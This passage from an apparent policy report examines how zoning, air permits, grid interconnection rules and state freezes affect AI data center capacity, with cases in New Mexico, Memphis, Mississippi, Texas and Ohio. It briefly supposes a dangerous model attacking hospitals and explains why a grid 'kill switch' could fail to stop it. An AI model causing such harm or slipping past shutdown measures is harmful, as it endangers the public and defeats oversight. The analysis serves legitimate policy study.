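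The opposite effect would show up in how fast techniques spread. Researchers could record how long rivals took to match a developer's unpublished advance, and whether they had hired someone who worked on it. If rivals caught up much sooner after such a hire, staff moving between companies would be shortening the lead that a careful developer could use for testing.

Evidence on the whistleblower clauses will start to arrive in January 2027, when the attorney general must begin publishing annual anonymized summaries of covered employees' reports, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). A count of reports will not show whether any developer changed its plans. Bonta's lawsuit could show this if it forces OpenAI to hand over messages from June and July 2026. Those messages might show whether an employee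 warned that the sandbox was unsafe, who received the warning and why the tests continued.

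## Do zoning and permits limit computing capacity?

Zoning boards and environmental agencies can delay a data center by months or years, but so far they have barely limited the computing capacity of frontier developers. Most of the communities known to have paused data centers in 2026 had no large project to stop. xAI built one of the two largest AI data centers in the United States around Memphis, despite some of the fiercest local opposition in the country.

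### The approvals a data center needs

Officials may refuse a discretionary approval or attach conditions to it. They must grant a by-right approval if the project meets written standards. A large data center on undeveloped land usually needs most of these:

| Approval | Who usually decides | Discretionary? | What a delay holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | City council or county commission | Yes, very | Buying the land |
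| Use permit | Planning or zoning board | Yes, within criteria in the local code | Final design and financing |
| Environmental review (some states) | The agency considering the project | It informs other decisions | Every approval that depends on it |
| Air permit | State or county air agency | Partly | Generators, and sometimes all the site's power |
| Water supply and discharge | Water utility and state environmental agency | Partly | Cooling |
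| Building permit | Building department | Mostly no | Construction |

Elected officials have the most freedom when deciding whether to rezone land, because they are changing the law that applies to it. City councils in Arizona have unanimously rejected major AI data centers after local campaigns, according to Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026). To refuse a use permit, a board generally needs evidence that the project fails a test in the local code, such as compatibility with its neighbors. A company can often avoid both decisions by buying a building on land already zoned for heavy industry.

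California and New York require agencies to study a project's environmental effects before granting a discretionary approval, but most states have no such law for private projects. A review can take more than a year, and opponents can challenge it in court.

Data centers need air permits for their generators. Nearly all have diesel generators for power cuts, and a growing number burn gas on site because the grid cannot serve them soon enough. An air agency has to decide whether the applicant's emissions estimates are believable, and it may have to hold a hearing, but it cannot refuse a permit on the grounds that it dislikes AI.

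The more a developer has already spent, the more a delay costs it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capital costs a developer 8% a year. If a council postpones a rezoning for six months after the developer has spent $20 million on land options and design, the delay costs it $800,000. If an agency postpones an air permit for six months after the developer has spent $3 billion on buildings and $20 billion on chips, the delay costs it $920 million, not counting lost sales.

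A town council can refuse a project for a wide range of reasons, but it usually has to decide early, when a delay does the project little harm. A state air agency can do the project enormous harm later, but by law it considers little besides emissions.

### An air permit in New Mexico

Oracle's Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, part of a building program for OpenAI, has had one of the best-documented permit delays. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the delay through public filings. All three work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that forecasts data center construction.

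The campus would have generated its own electricity at two gas plants. A plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year faces much stricter rules, so the applicant asked for limits of 248.90 tons on one plant and 249.97 on the other. Together they would have emitted almost 499 tons. New Mexico's environment department found that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388, and it doubted that limits so close to the threshold were enforceable.

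In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the department postponed its decision by three months and ordered a hearing. Oracle withdrew the turbines in April and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons, 93% less.

The fuel cells still needed gas, but the New Mexico State Land Office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In May, the federal energy regulator opened a full review of the route. SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for the campus's first power from 2027 to 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027.

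If SemiAnalysis is right, these decisions will delay OpenAI by about two years at a very large site. They also led to a much cleaner design. But the agencies were examining emissions, land and historic sites, so they had no reason to ask what OpenAI would train there.

### The pauses of 2026

Local moratoriums on data centers spread quickly in 2026, but counts of them are inconsistent. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, had found more than 54 by May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The newsletter Interconnected counted 183 active ones in August. By October 7, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban, according to ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). That is about 1.3% of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States.

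Fortune (2026) reported that the number of opposition groups also grew, from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that most of the local measures were temporary.

State law determines whether local governments may adopt moratoriums on development. *Moratorium Nation* (2026) divides states into those that expressly allow local moratoriums, those where the power is implied, and those that restrict or prohibit them. In California, a city council can halt a type of development for 45 days by a four-fifths vote and extend the halt for up to two years in total.

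Many local moratoriums on data centers did not block any pending project. Boise adopted one on November 10 and acknowledged that it had no applications for the "mega data centers" it was banning. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 to protect its water supply, also without a specific proposal, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Superior, Wisconsin, acted after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, where Superior's rules do not apply. These moratoriums could still leave companies with fewer places to build later.

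New York went further in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, the first statewide moratorium on large new data centers, according to Jones Day (2026). The order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for sites that use at least 50 megawatts. That threshold would cover any modern frontier training campus, but none of the five largest campuses is in New York. The order also does not affect local zoning decisions, so a company can still get a site rezoned during the pause.

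Maine's governor vetoed a data center freeze that would have lasted until November 2027. It would have stopped almost nothing, because SemiAnalysis knew of less than 5 megawatts planned in the state. Oregon stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits for data centers on October 9, and the freeze will last until July 2027, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026). Texas, a far larger market, had frozen its state environmental permits in September.

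California cities have acted on data centers, while the state legislature mostly did not. LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) reported at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans in the state since June. Fewer than 26 cities have barred construction, because the count includes proposed measures and resolutions, which may only state an opinion.

Voters have been even less welcoming to data centers than councils have. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a Ballotpedia count of at least 50 local ballot measures in 13 states during 2026. By November 4, voters had decided 47 of them and favored tighter control in 46, or 98%, sometimes by rejecting a proposal that would have encouraged development. The measures' subjects included zoning, noise, energy and water use, and whether voters must approve new projects.

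These votes are weak evidence of national opinion, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. But the votes give local politicians in those places a good reason to refuse the next project. Six days after the election, the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium until June 30, 2027.

### Seventy-five projects or three

The two best-known counts of how much construction all this has stopped seem to contradict each other. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that local opposition had blocked or delayed in three months. SemiAnalysis found only three projects, with about 2.3 gigawatts between them, that local moratoriums were likely to delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. They were measuring different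 things:

| | Data Center Watch | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to March 2026 | Moratoriums as of October 2026 |
| Cause of delay | Any local opposition | Local moratoriums |
| Units | Projects and dollars | Gigawatts |
| Result | 75 projects, $130 billion | Three projects, 2.3 gigawatts |
| Denominator | None | 21 gigawatts in moratorium areas |
| Product for sale | Project-level data and political analysis | Construction forecasts for individual sites |

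The 2.3 gigawatts likely to be delayed are 11% of the 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoriums, up from 7.5% (1.5 of 20 gigawatts) in SemiAnalysis's September estimate a few weeks earlier. They equal about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects to come online nationwide in 2027.

Data Center Watch's total cannot be expressed as a percentage of everything companies were planning, because it does not come with a value for those plans, so it can only be compared with other periods. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at $156 billion, so opponents disrupted 83% as much in that one quarter as in all of 2025. Press headlines reported $68 billion for the second quarter of 2026, about half the first-quarter total, even though moratoriums were spreading. A few huge projects can affect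 the dollar total more than a hundred small-town moratoriums.

Converting dollars into gigawatts brings the counts closer together. By common rough estimates, a gigawatt of AI data center costs about $12 billion without chips and $40 billion with them. At those prices, $130 billion would pay for about 11 gigawatts if the companies' announced figures exclude chips, or about 3 if they include them.

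Most of the remaining gap depends on which projects were likely to be built. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opponents rarely stop a project that has secured funding, equipment and a grid connection, and more often defeat a rezoning for a data center that is still only a proposal. SemiAnalysis leaves unlikely projects out of its near-term forecasts, so their cancellation does not change those forecasts. That makes sense for predicting capacity in 2027, but a data center whose proposal fails today might otherwise have opened in 2029.

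SemiAnalysis's figure of 2.3 gigawatts is also closer to a minimum for government delays than a total. A count of local moratoriums would miss the New Mexico campus, whose delays came from an air permit and a pipeline. The count also leaves out the Texas permit freeze.

Barkin and colleagues explain that few moratoriums affected any planned capacity because most of the capacity in restricted areas already had legal protection or did not need the affected approval until after the pause would end. In many states, a builder that has permits and has done substantial work gains a vested right to finish under the old rules. By November, about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in the top 20 states in 2027 was under construction.

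Both companies have a stake in what they report. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI research and security-testing firm, according to Gizmodo, and its reports are worth more to buyers who fear local opposition. SemiAnalysis sells its data to data center operators, chip vendors and investors, according to its *Datacenter Industry Model*, and has publicly defended a forecast of very fast growth. These interests do not make either count wrong, but outsiders cannot easily check how far the project lists overlap because both companies reserve the full lists for paying customers.

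Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported a warning from the research firm Sightline Climate that as many as half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could face delays. This third figure is even less useful for judging permits because the firm's reasons included shortages of power and grid equipment, so it would be high even if every town welcomed data centers.

A delayed or blocked project may also reappear elsewhere. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe developers withdrawing before a vote, so that other counties have no public rejection to cite, and then moving to a place more likely to approve the project or to land that needs fewer approvals. Large companies keep several sites in reserve for this purpose. A six-month delay to 2.3 gigawatts would be a minor setback for the industry but a serious problem for a single developer that had counted on all of it,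 because 2.3 gigawatts is nearly twice the estimated capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's largest site.

### xAI in Memphis

In June 2024, xAI chose a former Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis for its first large data center, now called Colossus 1. The building was already industrial, so the City Council did not vote on the project. After 122 days of work, the company had 100,000 chips there ready to train models.

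xAI could not immediately get enough electricity from the grid for its Memphis data center. Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city-owned utility, could supply about 50 megawatts at first. To supply more than 100, the utility needed approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company it buys from. The authority's board approved 150 megawatts in November 2024.

By then xAI had brought in gas turbines on trailers. In the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, counted 35 in aerial photographs and estimated their capacity at about 420 megawatts, nearly three times what the authority had approved. The factory is near Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood with long-standing industrial pollution.

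The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, had treated xAI's turbines as temporary equipment that needed no permit for the first 364 days. Environmental lawyers disputed that reading of the law. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, and the department granted it on July 2, when Colossus had already been running for about ten months. The permit allows 247 megawatts and was due to expire on January 2, 2027. xAI removed other turbines as more grid power became available.

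The department could have stopped the turbines at the start, when xAI had no other way to run most of its chips. Local agencies rarely have that much leverage over a frontier developer. The department gave it up through its interpretation of the rules, and the conditions in the permit it later issued concerned air pollution.

### Across the state line to Southaven

For Colossus 2, xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis, near the Mississippi border, and the site of a former power plant across the border in Southaven. Turbines in Mississippi supply electricity to the computers in Tennessee. Shelby County's health department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, has no authority in Mississippi, so xAI could avoid its regulation of the turbines without moving the data center.

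Mississippi's environmental agency also let xAI run temporary turbines without an air permit. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that portable turbines are not exempt from federal permit requirements. The same month, Mississippi Governor Tate Reeves announced that xAI would spend more than $20 billion on a data center in Southaven.

The NAACP, the civil rights organization, and its Mississippi conference sued xAI and its affiliate MZX Tech in April 2026. They accuse the companies of running the plant without the required permits and pollution controls, and want a court to order those controls and impose penalties. They allege that the plant emits more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. If the nitrogen oxide figure is right,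 the plant emits at least 20 times the amount that would have triggered stricter rules in New Mexico. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) gives a timeline of the case.

The Clean Air Act allows penalties of more than $120,000 a day for each violation, or about $44 million for a violation that lasts a year. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a frontier developer could face much larger fines under the Clean Air Act.

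In June, the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI and end it, citing national security. xAI told an appeals court that the military relies on its chatbot, Grok, for targeting. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the federal government join but ruled that it could not dismiss the suit on its own. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reported that the department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it has that power.

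On October 30, Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case and rejected its argument that the turbines were "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She has not decided whether xAI broke the law. Residents are suing over noise from the plant in a separate proposed class action, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

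Mississippi's permit board has meanwhile sided with the company. It had allowed SpaceX, xAI's parent company, to install 41 permanent turbines in Southaven, and *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reported that it upheld the permit after a hearing on November 9 and 10. The permit lets the company legally power the site in future, but it would not excuse any earlier violations the NAACP proves.

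On October 20, 2026, more than two years after xAI chose the Electrolux factory for Colossus, the Memphis City Council voted 7–5 for a 135-day pause on data centers. An 18-month version had failed in a 6–6 tie. If counted from the vote, the pause would end in early March 2027. The council is using the time to discuss permanent zoning rules, which may affect the next data center but come too late to keep Colossus out of the city.

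The NAACP's lawsuit is the main remaining threat to xAI's computing capacity around Memphis. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls such suits an essential backstop when regulators fail to act. An order to shut down turbines could interrupt training at Colossus 2. But the plaintiffs are asking for permits and pollution controls, so xAI could restart the turbines once it met those demands, without changing Grok.

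### What communities ask for

Local governments have won real concessions from data center companies, and they are asking for more. These are the main kinds:

| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Land | Limits on size and minimum distances from homes |
| Noise | Limits set by ordinance or ballot measure |
| Electricity | Payment for the grid upgrades that a site requires |
| Water | Detailed studies of water use, or new treatment plants |
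| Air | Cleaner generators, such as Oracle's fuel cells in New Mexico |
| Money | Payments to the community, or guarantees in return for tax breaks |
| Disclosure | An end to confidentiality agreements with local officials |

Some commitments companies make to host cities are expensive. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it to the city for $10 a year, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. In Memphis, xAI promised an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater for cooling, and the city agreed to spend a quarter of its property tax revenue from the company on nearby neighborhoods. Barkin and colleagues say Amazon and Google have started to drop confidentiality agreements.

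Neither these conditions nor the reasons cities give for their pauses concern how a developer trains, tests or releases a model. Memphis's draft ordinance covers electricity, backup generators, batteries, water, traffic, lighting, vibration, noise, air quality and emergency services. Boise listed much the same problems, as did Marshalltown, Iowa, which adopted a four-month moratorium in August.

Local officials are mostly asking for what residents want, but the law would make it hard for them to ask for more. Zoning governs land use, and courts expect permit conditions to relate to a project's effects on its surroundings. A county that required a developer to test its AI models for bioweapons risk would have to explain how the test related to the building. Even if it could, state law in California and Illinois would probably void the requirement.

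A voluntary agreement could go further, because a company can promise things that a county has no power to require. The county would also have better legal grounds for emergency requirements, and could require the owner to name the developer using the site, provide a contact who answers at any hour, and practice cutting the power to the computers. A fire department could want these measures for ordinary reasons, and they would also help a state that needed to stop a dangerous model quickly. None of the communities described here has asked for them.

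### Following projects from proposal to power

Researchers could resolve much of the dispute over numbers by combining Data Center Watch's project list with SemiAnalysis's. For each project, they would need to record which approval delayed it and for how many months, whether the company had bought equipment, and whether the same capacity opened elsewhere. If most of the 75 projects had no customer or power supply, SemiAnalysis's low estimate would be more accurate. If many had both and were never built elsewhere, local opposition would be limiting capacity more than SemiAnalysis estimates.

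To learn whether permits limit frontier AI in particular, researchers would have to compare the capacity each developer planned for a given date with what it had running. Suppose a developer planned to have 5 gigawatts running at the end of 2027 and had 4. If late chips caused 900 megawatts of the shortfall and permits caused 100, permits would have reduced its planned capacity by 2%. If permits had instead caused 900 megawatts of the shortfall, the reduction would have been 18%, probably enough to change the developer's training plans.

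Researchers would also need to know whether the developer postponed a training run or handled the shortfall another way. Developers have these records, but no zoning board or air agency is known to have asked for them.

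## Is electricity a stronger lever than land?

Electricity gives a state more leverage over AI developers than land does, because one order can hold up hundreds of projects at once. Texas issued such an order in August 2026. But the richest developers increasingly build their own power plants. Grid officials also have no more authority over AI models than a zoning board does.

### How a data center gets power

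A company that wants hundreds of megawatts first asks the local utility for a connection and says how much power it needs and when. The utility and the regional grid operator then study whether existing lines and power plants can supply the site safely, and what new equipment it would require. If the company accepts the cost and the date, it signs a contract and the utility builds the lines and substations. This process, called interconnection, can take years.

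Four bodies share control over it:

| Body | What it controls | How it can affect a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Local lines and the contract with the customer | Delay a connection or ask for more money up front |
| State utility commission | Retail prices and contract terms | Approve or reject the utility's terms |
| Regional grid operator | The reliability of the high-voltage grid | Delay a study, or order cuts in an emergency |
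| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Transmission between states | Change the rules for studies and transmission charges |

None of the four can turn away a developer just because it dislikes the company. A utility generally has to serve customers in its territory on published terms and without unfair discrimination, so it would struggle to justify refusing a developer over how that developer tests its models.

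Most of Texas has its own grid, which is largely outside FERC's authority. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid, and the state's utility commission supervises it. Texas officials therefore have more control over a data center's electricity than officials in any other large state.

### What FERC decided in 2026

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told FERC to write a rule for connecting customers of 20 megawatts or more. The industry expected one national rule, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Instead, on June 18, 2026, FERC sent separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. Each operator had 60 days to justify its existing terms for large customers or explain how it would change them. The operators had to cover how they study connection requests,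 how they keep other customers from paying data centers' costs, and how they treat data centers that sit beside a power plant or agree to use less power when the grid is busy.

FERC claimed exclusive authority over interstate transmission service for large customers, including studies of the upgrades they need. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026), the states keep control over the terms of retail sales, who may sell electricity to these customers, and siting and construction. If FERC's reforms cut a three-year study to one year, a state would lose some of the leverage it gets from delay, but it could still set the retail price.

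FERC protected the states' authority again on October 9, when it rejected most of a plan from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Part of the plan would have let PJM cut power to large customers in some circumstances if they had not brought matching new generation, and FERC said this part intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM has since proposed to study large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

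FERC could still act more forcefully. Commissioner David LaCerte said the commission would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to find their own (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). But the June orders apply only in the six regions, and three of the country's five largest AI data centers, in Memphis, Abilene and Atlanta, are outside those regions.

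### What AEP Ohio charges

A large-load tariff sets the prices and contract terms for very large customers. Its main purpose is to keep other customers from paying for lines that a utility builds for a data center that never opens.

AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus and its suburbs, including New Albany, provides one of the best-known examples. It stopped signing new data center contracts in central Ohio in March 2023 because it could not supply all the companies that were asking. In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a tariff for new data centers larger than 25 megawatts, over the objections of large technology companies. These are its main terms:

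| Term | AEP Ohio's rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum payment | The customer pays for at least 85% of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less | Reserving far more than the site needs |
| Contract length | Up to 12 years, including up to four years in which the site builds up to full use | Leaving before the new lines are paid for |
| Collateral | The customer must show that it can pay, and a financially weak one must offer security | Unpaid bills after a bankruptcy |
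| Exit fee | The customer pays to cancel the project or end the contract early | Abandoning a site at other customers' expense |

Some utilities and grid operators add a curtailment term, which lets them reduce a customer's supply under set conditions. AEP Ohio's tariff relies mainly on financial terms, but the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the central United States, offers large customers an interruptible connection for up to seven years, according to Foley & Lardner. Developers get power sooner if they accept that the supply will sometimes stop.

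To see how the minimum payment works, suppose a company reserves 500 megawatts from AEP Ohio, but its demand never exceeds 300 once the site is fully built. The minimum is 85% of 500, or 425 megawatts. At an invented price of $10,000 a month for each megawatt of capacity, the bills would be:

| | Paying for actual use | Paying the 85% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Megawatts billed | 300 | 425 |
| Monthly charge | $3 million | $4.25 million |
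| Annual charge | $36 million | $51 million |

The company pays $15 million a year for capacity it does not use. The electricity itself costs extra. If the company canceled and the exit fee equaled three years of minimum payments, it would owe $153 million.

These sums would burden a speculator far more than a frontier developer. A frontier developer's 500-megawatt data center might cost $20 billion including chips, and an extra $15 million a year is less than 0.1% of that. A speculator who reserves power in the hope of finding a tenant would owe $51 million a year for an undeveloped site.

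After the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio's queue of data center requests fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13. The drop may overstate the loss of real data centers, because developers often ask several utilities for power and build at only one site, and some applicants have no customer. The tariff probably helped the largest developers by removing speculative requests that were competing with theirs. A utility commission that wanted to slow frontier AI through prices would have to set charges far higher than AEP Ohio's and justify them as the cost of supplying electricity.

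### The Texas "kill switch"

Texas Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, covers customers that want at least 75 megawatts. They must show that they control the site, disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state, and pay at least $100,000 for a study, a trivial amount for a company planning a billion-dollar data center.

The law also lets ERCOT reduce data centers' use of the grid in two stages when power is short. As supplies run low, ERCOT must first use nearly all the reserves and other services it can buy on the market. It can then order a large customer with enough backup generation to start its generators or use less power. If the shortage becomes so severe that utilities have to start blackouts, they can also disconnect large customers. Large customers that connect after 2025 must have equipment that makes this possible.

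SB 6 has a related rule for data centers that buy power directly from an existing plant. ERCOT and the utility commission review many of these deals because they can take electricity away from other customers. The commission had approved two by May 2026, including one between a 1,099-megawatt gas plant and a 760-megawatt data center in Freestone County. In both, the data center must cut its use or switch to backup within 30 minutes of an ERCOT instruction, and the plant must return its full output to the grid, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

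SB 6, which journalists nicknamed the "kill switch" bill, would be a very poor way to stop a dangerous model because ERCOT can act only when the grid is short of power. If a model began attacking hospitals on a mild April night, when Texas had plenty of electricity, the law would give ERCOT no grounds to intervene.

Even during a shortage, the computers might keep running, because the law allows customers to switch to their own generators, which helps the grid as much as turning the computers off. The developer could also be running copies of the model in other states. ERCOT can see how many megawatts a site uses but not which programs it runs, so a full disconnection could interrupt hundreds of harmless services along with the dangerous one.

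California's proposed shutdown authority would at least target the company that controls the model. A state could cut off electricity to help enforce such an order, but it would need separate legal authority and would also have to stop the on-site generators.

### The Texas freeze

Abbott was an unlikely person to halt data centers. He had signed a 20-year tax break for them in 2015, and in November 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". By the summer of 2026, rural voters were angry about electricity and water, and he was running for reelection.

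In June, Abbott told ERCOT and the utility commission to make data centers pay the full cost of the equipment that serves them. The commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, replied in July by describing what the agencies had already done and asking the legislature for more authority. On August 3, Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection to the Texas grid, and new approvals stopped until it was finished, according to *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026). Companies had to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reported that companies that refused could lose access to the grid.

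Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, puts the queue at more than five times Texas's 2023 record demand of about 85 gigawatts. ERCOT had been about to start a review called Batch Zero but postponed it for the audit.

A data center with its own power plant could avoid the August order by staying off the grid. On September 21, Abbott made that option much harder by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits for data center projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). The commission issues the air permits that gas plants need and the stormwater permits that large building sites need. The halt was to last until ERCOT and the state's water planners completed their audits.

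The environmental commission did not stop all its work. FracTracker, a group that monitors the oil and gas industry, and Public Citizen found 35 permitting actions for data center projects in the following weeks. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, breaks them down:

| Action | Number |
|---|---|
| Fast-tracked an application or assigned an engineer to it | 14 |
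| Approved stormwater coverage | 11 |
| Certified an emissions estimate | 7 |
| Issued a public notice | 3 |

Abbott's press secretary answered that the pause covered approving permits, not processing them, and that "no permits have been approved." That accounts for the 14 applications that moved ahead and the three notices, but not for the 11 stormwater approvals, which builders need before they can clear and grade a large site (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). Some of these approvals had gone through an automated filing system. The commission then suspended 17 construction approvals, closed the system and made companies apply on paper.

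Abbott lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted that he would lift the pause as soon as voting ended. On November 13, his office told the environmental commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and permits resumed by November 16, eight weeks after they had stopped. ERCOT had answers from 433 of the 465 large customers it surveyed but had not published its findings. One of the first approvals was for a gas plant of about 750 megawatts at SpaceX's proposed $24 billion data center at Starbase, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026).

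The freeze may return. ERCOT plans to publish its audit on December 10, and the utility commission will discuss it a week later. Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. She wants union labor, an end to subsidies and confidentiality agreements, proof that households will not pay more for power or water, and a say for communities over where data centers go. On her first day, she could replace Abbott's instructions and choose who chairs the utility and environmental commissions. Companies have about nine weeks between the day permits resumed and her inauguration to get as many permits as they can.

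Abbott's freeze shows that a governor can stop permits quickly, but because it rested on his instructions to agencies, he could also end it without a vote. A law would be harder to reverse but slower to take effect, since Texas bills passed in the spring generally don't take effect until September 1.

### What a long freeze could do to 2028

Barkin and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called a prolonged permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to their forecast. Writing two days before the election, they expected the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2028, with close to 30% of it in Texas. Construction had not started on most of that national total, so the 2028 capacity was much more exposed than the capacity due in 2027.

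They compared a December restart with two longer freezes. The freeze would last about eight months if Texas waited until its legislative session ended on May 31, and almost a year if it waited for new laws to take effect in late summer. Developers would lose five to nine months more than with a December restart.

SemiAnalysis also added up the capacity planned for 2028 in states where a candidate for governor wanted a pause. About 30 gigawatts would be exposed if that candidate won every race, compared with 5.7 if the less restrictive candidate did. These totals measure how much capacity a pause could affect, not how much it would delay. Voters in Texas and Georgia then elected governors who had campaigned for a pause.

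Abbott has since lifted the freeze, so the estimate needs adjusting. A new moratorium from January 19 to September 1 would last a little over seven months. If Texas was going to add 18 gigawatts evenly over 2028, or 1.5 a month, and every project slipped by seven months, about 10.5 gigawatts would open in 2029 instead. That is 17% of the capacity SemiAnalysis expected nationwide in 2028. The real delay would probably be much smaller, because many projects will already have their permits and others have time to spare. Even a third of that loss would exceed what SemiAnalysis expected local moratoriums to delay, which it put at 1.5 gigawatts in September and 2.3 in October.

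### Ways around the grid

The most important alternative to the grid is a power plant at the data center, on the customer's side of the utility's meter. SemiAnalysis counted firm orders for 75 gigawatts of on-site power equipment for AI by September 2026, including about 20 gigawatts ordered in the second quarter. Far less is running; Holbrook and colleagues expected on-site plants to supply about 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States by the end of 2026.

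Frontier developers are among the main customers for on-site power generation. OpenAI was about to open a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, powered by more than 500 gas engines and with no grid connection. Anthropic's largest planned campus in Texas will have over 1.5 gigawatts of off-grid generation. Google was long the most reluctant of the large companies to burn gas on site, but it is now installing 930 megawatts of turbines at a campus in Armstrong County, Texas.

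A power plant for a one-gigawatt data center costs about $5 billion. SemiAnalysis estimates that a gigawatt of computing can earn $100 billion a year at margins above 90%, so the plant would pay for itself in about 20 days. This assumes the whole site serves paying customers at high prices, but even with a tenth of the revenue, the plant would pay for itself in about seven months. Waiting two years for a utility to supply the power would forgo far more income than the plant costs.

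A company that builds its own power plant on site can avoid relying on the utility, but the plant is still subject to government regulation. A gas plant that would emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold Oracle tried to stay under in New Mexico, generally faces a full federal review, which can add years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that 250 megawatts of fairly clean generators, running all year, would emit about 241 tons. Around Dallas and Houston, where the air is worse, the threshold is 25 tons, and the same equipment would reach it at about 26 megawatts.

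Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, can avoid most of this. In Texas, one proposed 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant received its authorization in 26 days, for a $900 permit fee. But in August 2026, New Mexico's Supreme Court halted the air permit process for Oracle's campus even after the campus had switched to fuel cells.

A company can also go to another state. The Regulatory Review counts 38 states that offer tax incentives for data centers, so a developer that Texas turns away will have other offers. But it usually has to start a new grid study there, and no other state has Texas's combination of abundant land, cheap gas and quick permits. A power plant can even be in a different state from the computers it supplies, as xAI's turbines in Mississippi are.

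Building abroad takes longer and depends on federal decisions that governors don't control. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, but exporting advanced American chips there requires a federal license.

### Electricity and land compared

| | Land | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A council can usually pause approvals within weeks | A governor or utility can pause connections in a day |
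| Reach | Usually one town or county | Every project in a utility's territory, or in most of Texas |
| When it applies | Usually early, before the company has spent much | Often late, when buildings and chips may be waiting |
| Ease of evasion | Move to another county, or buy land already zoned for industry | Build a power plant, at about $5 billion per gigawatt, or move |

Electricity is the stronger lever for slowing many projects at once. AEP Ohio stopped signing data center contracts across central Ohio for more than two years without asking any town council. Electricity is also the stronger lever against a company that has already built its data center, which earns nothing without power.

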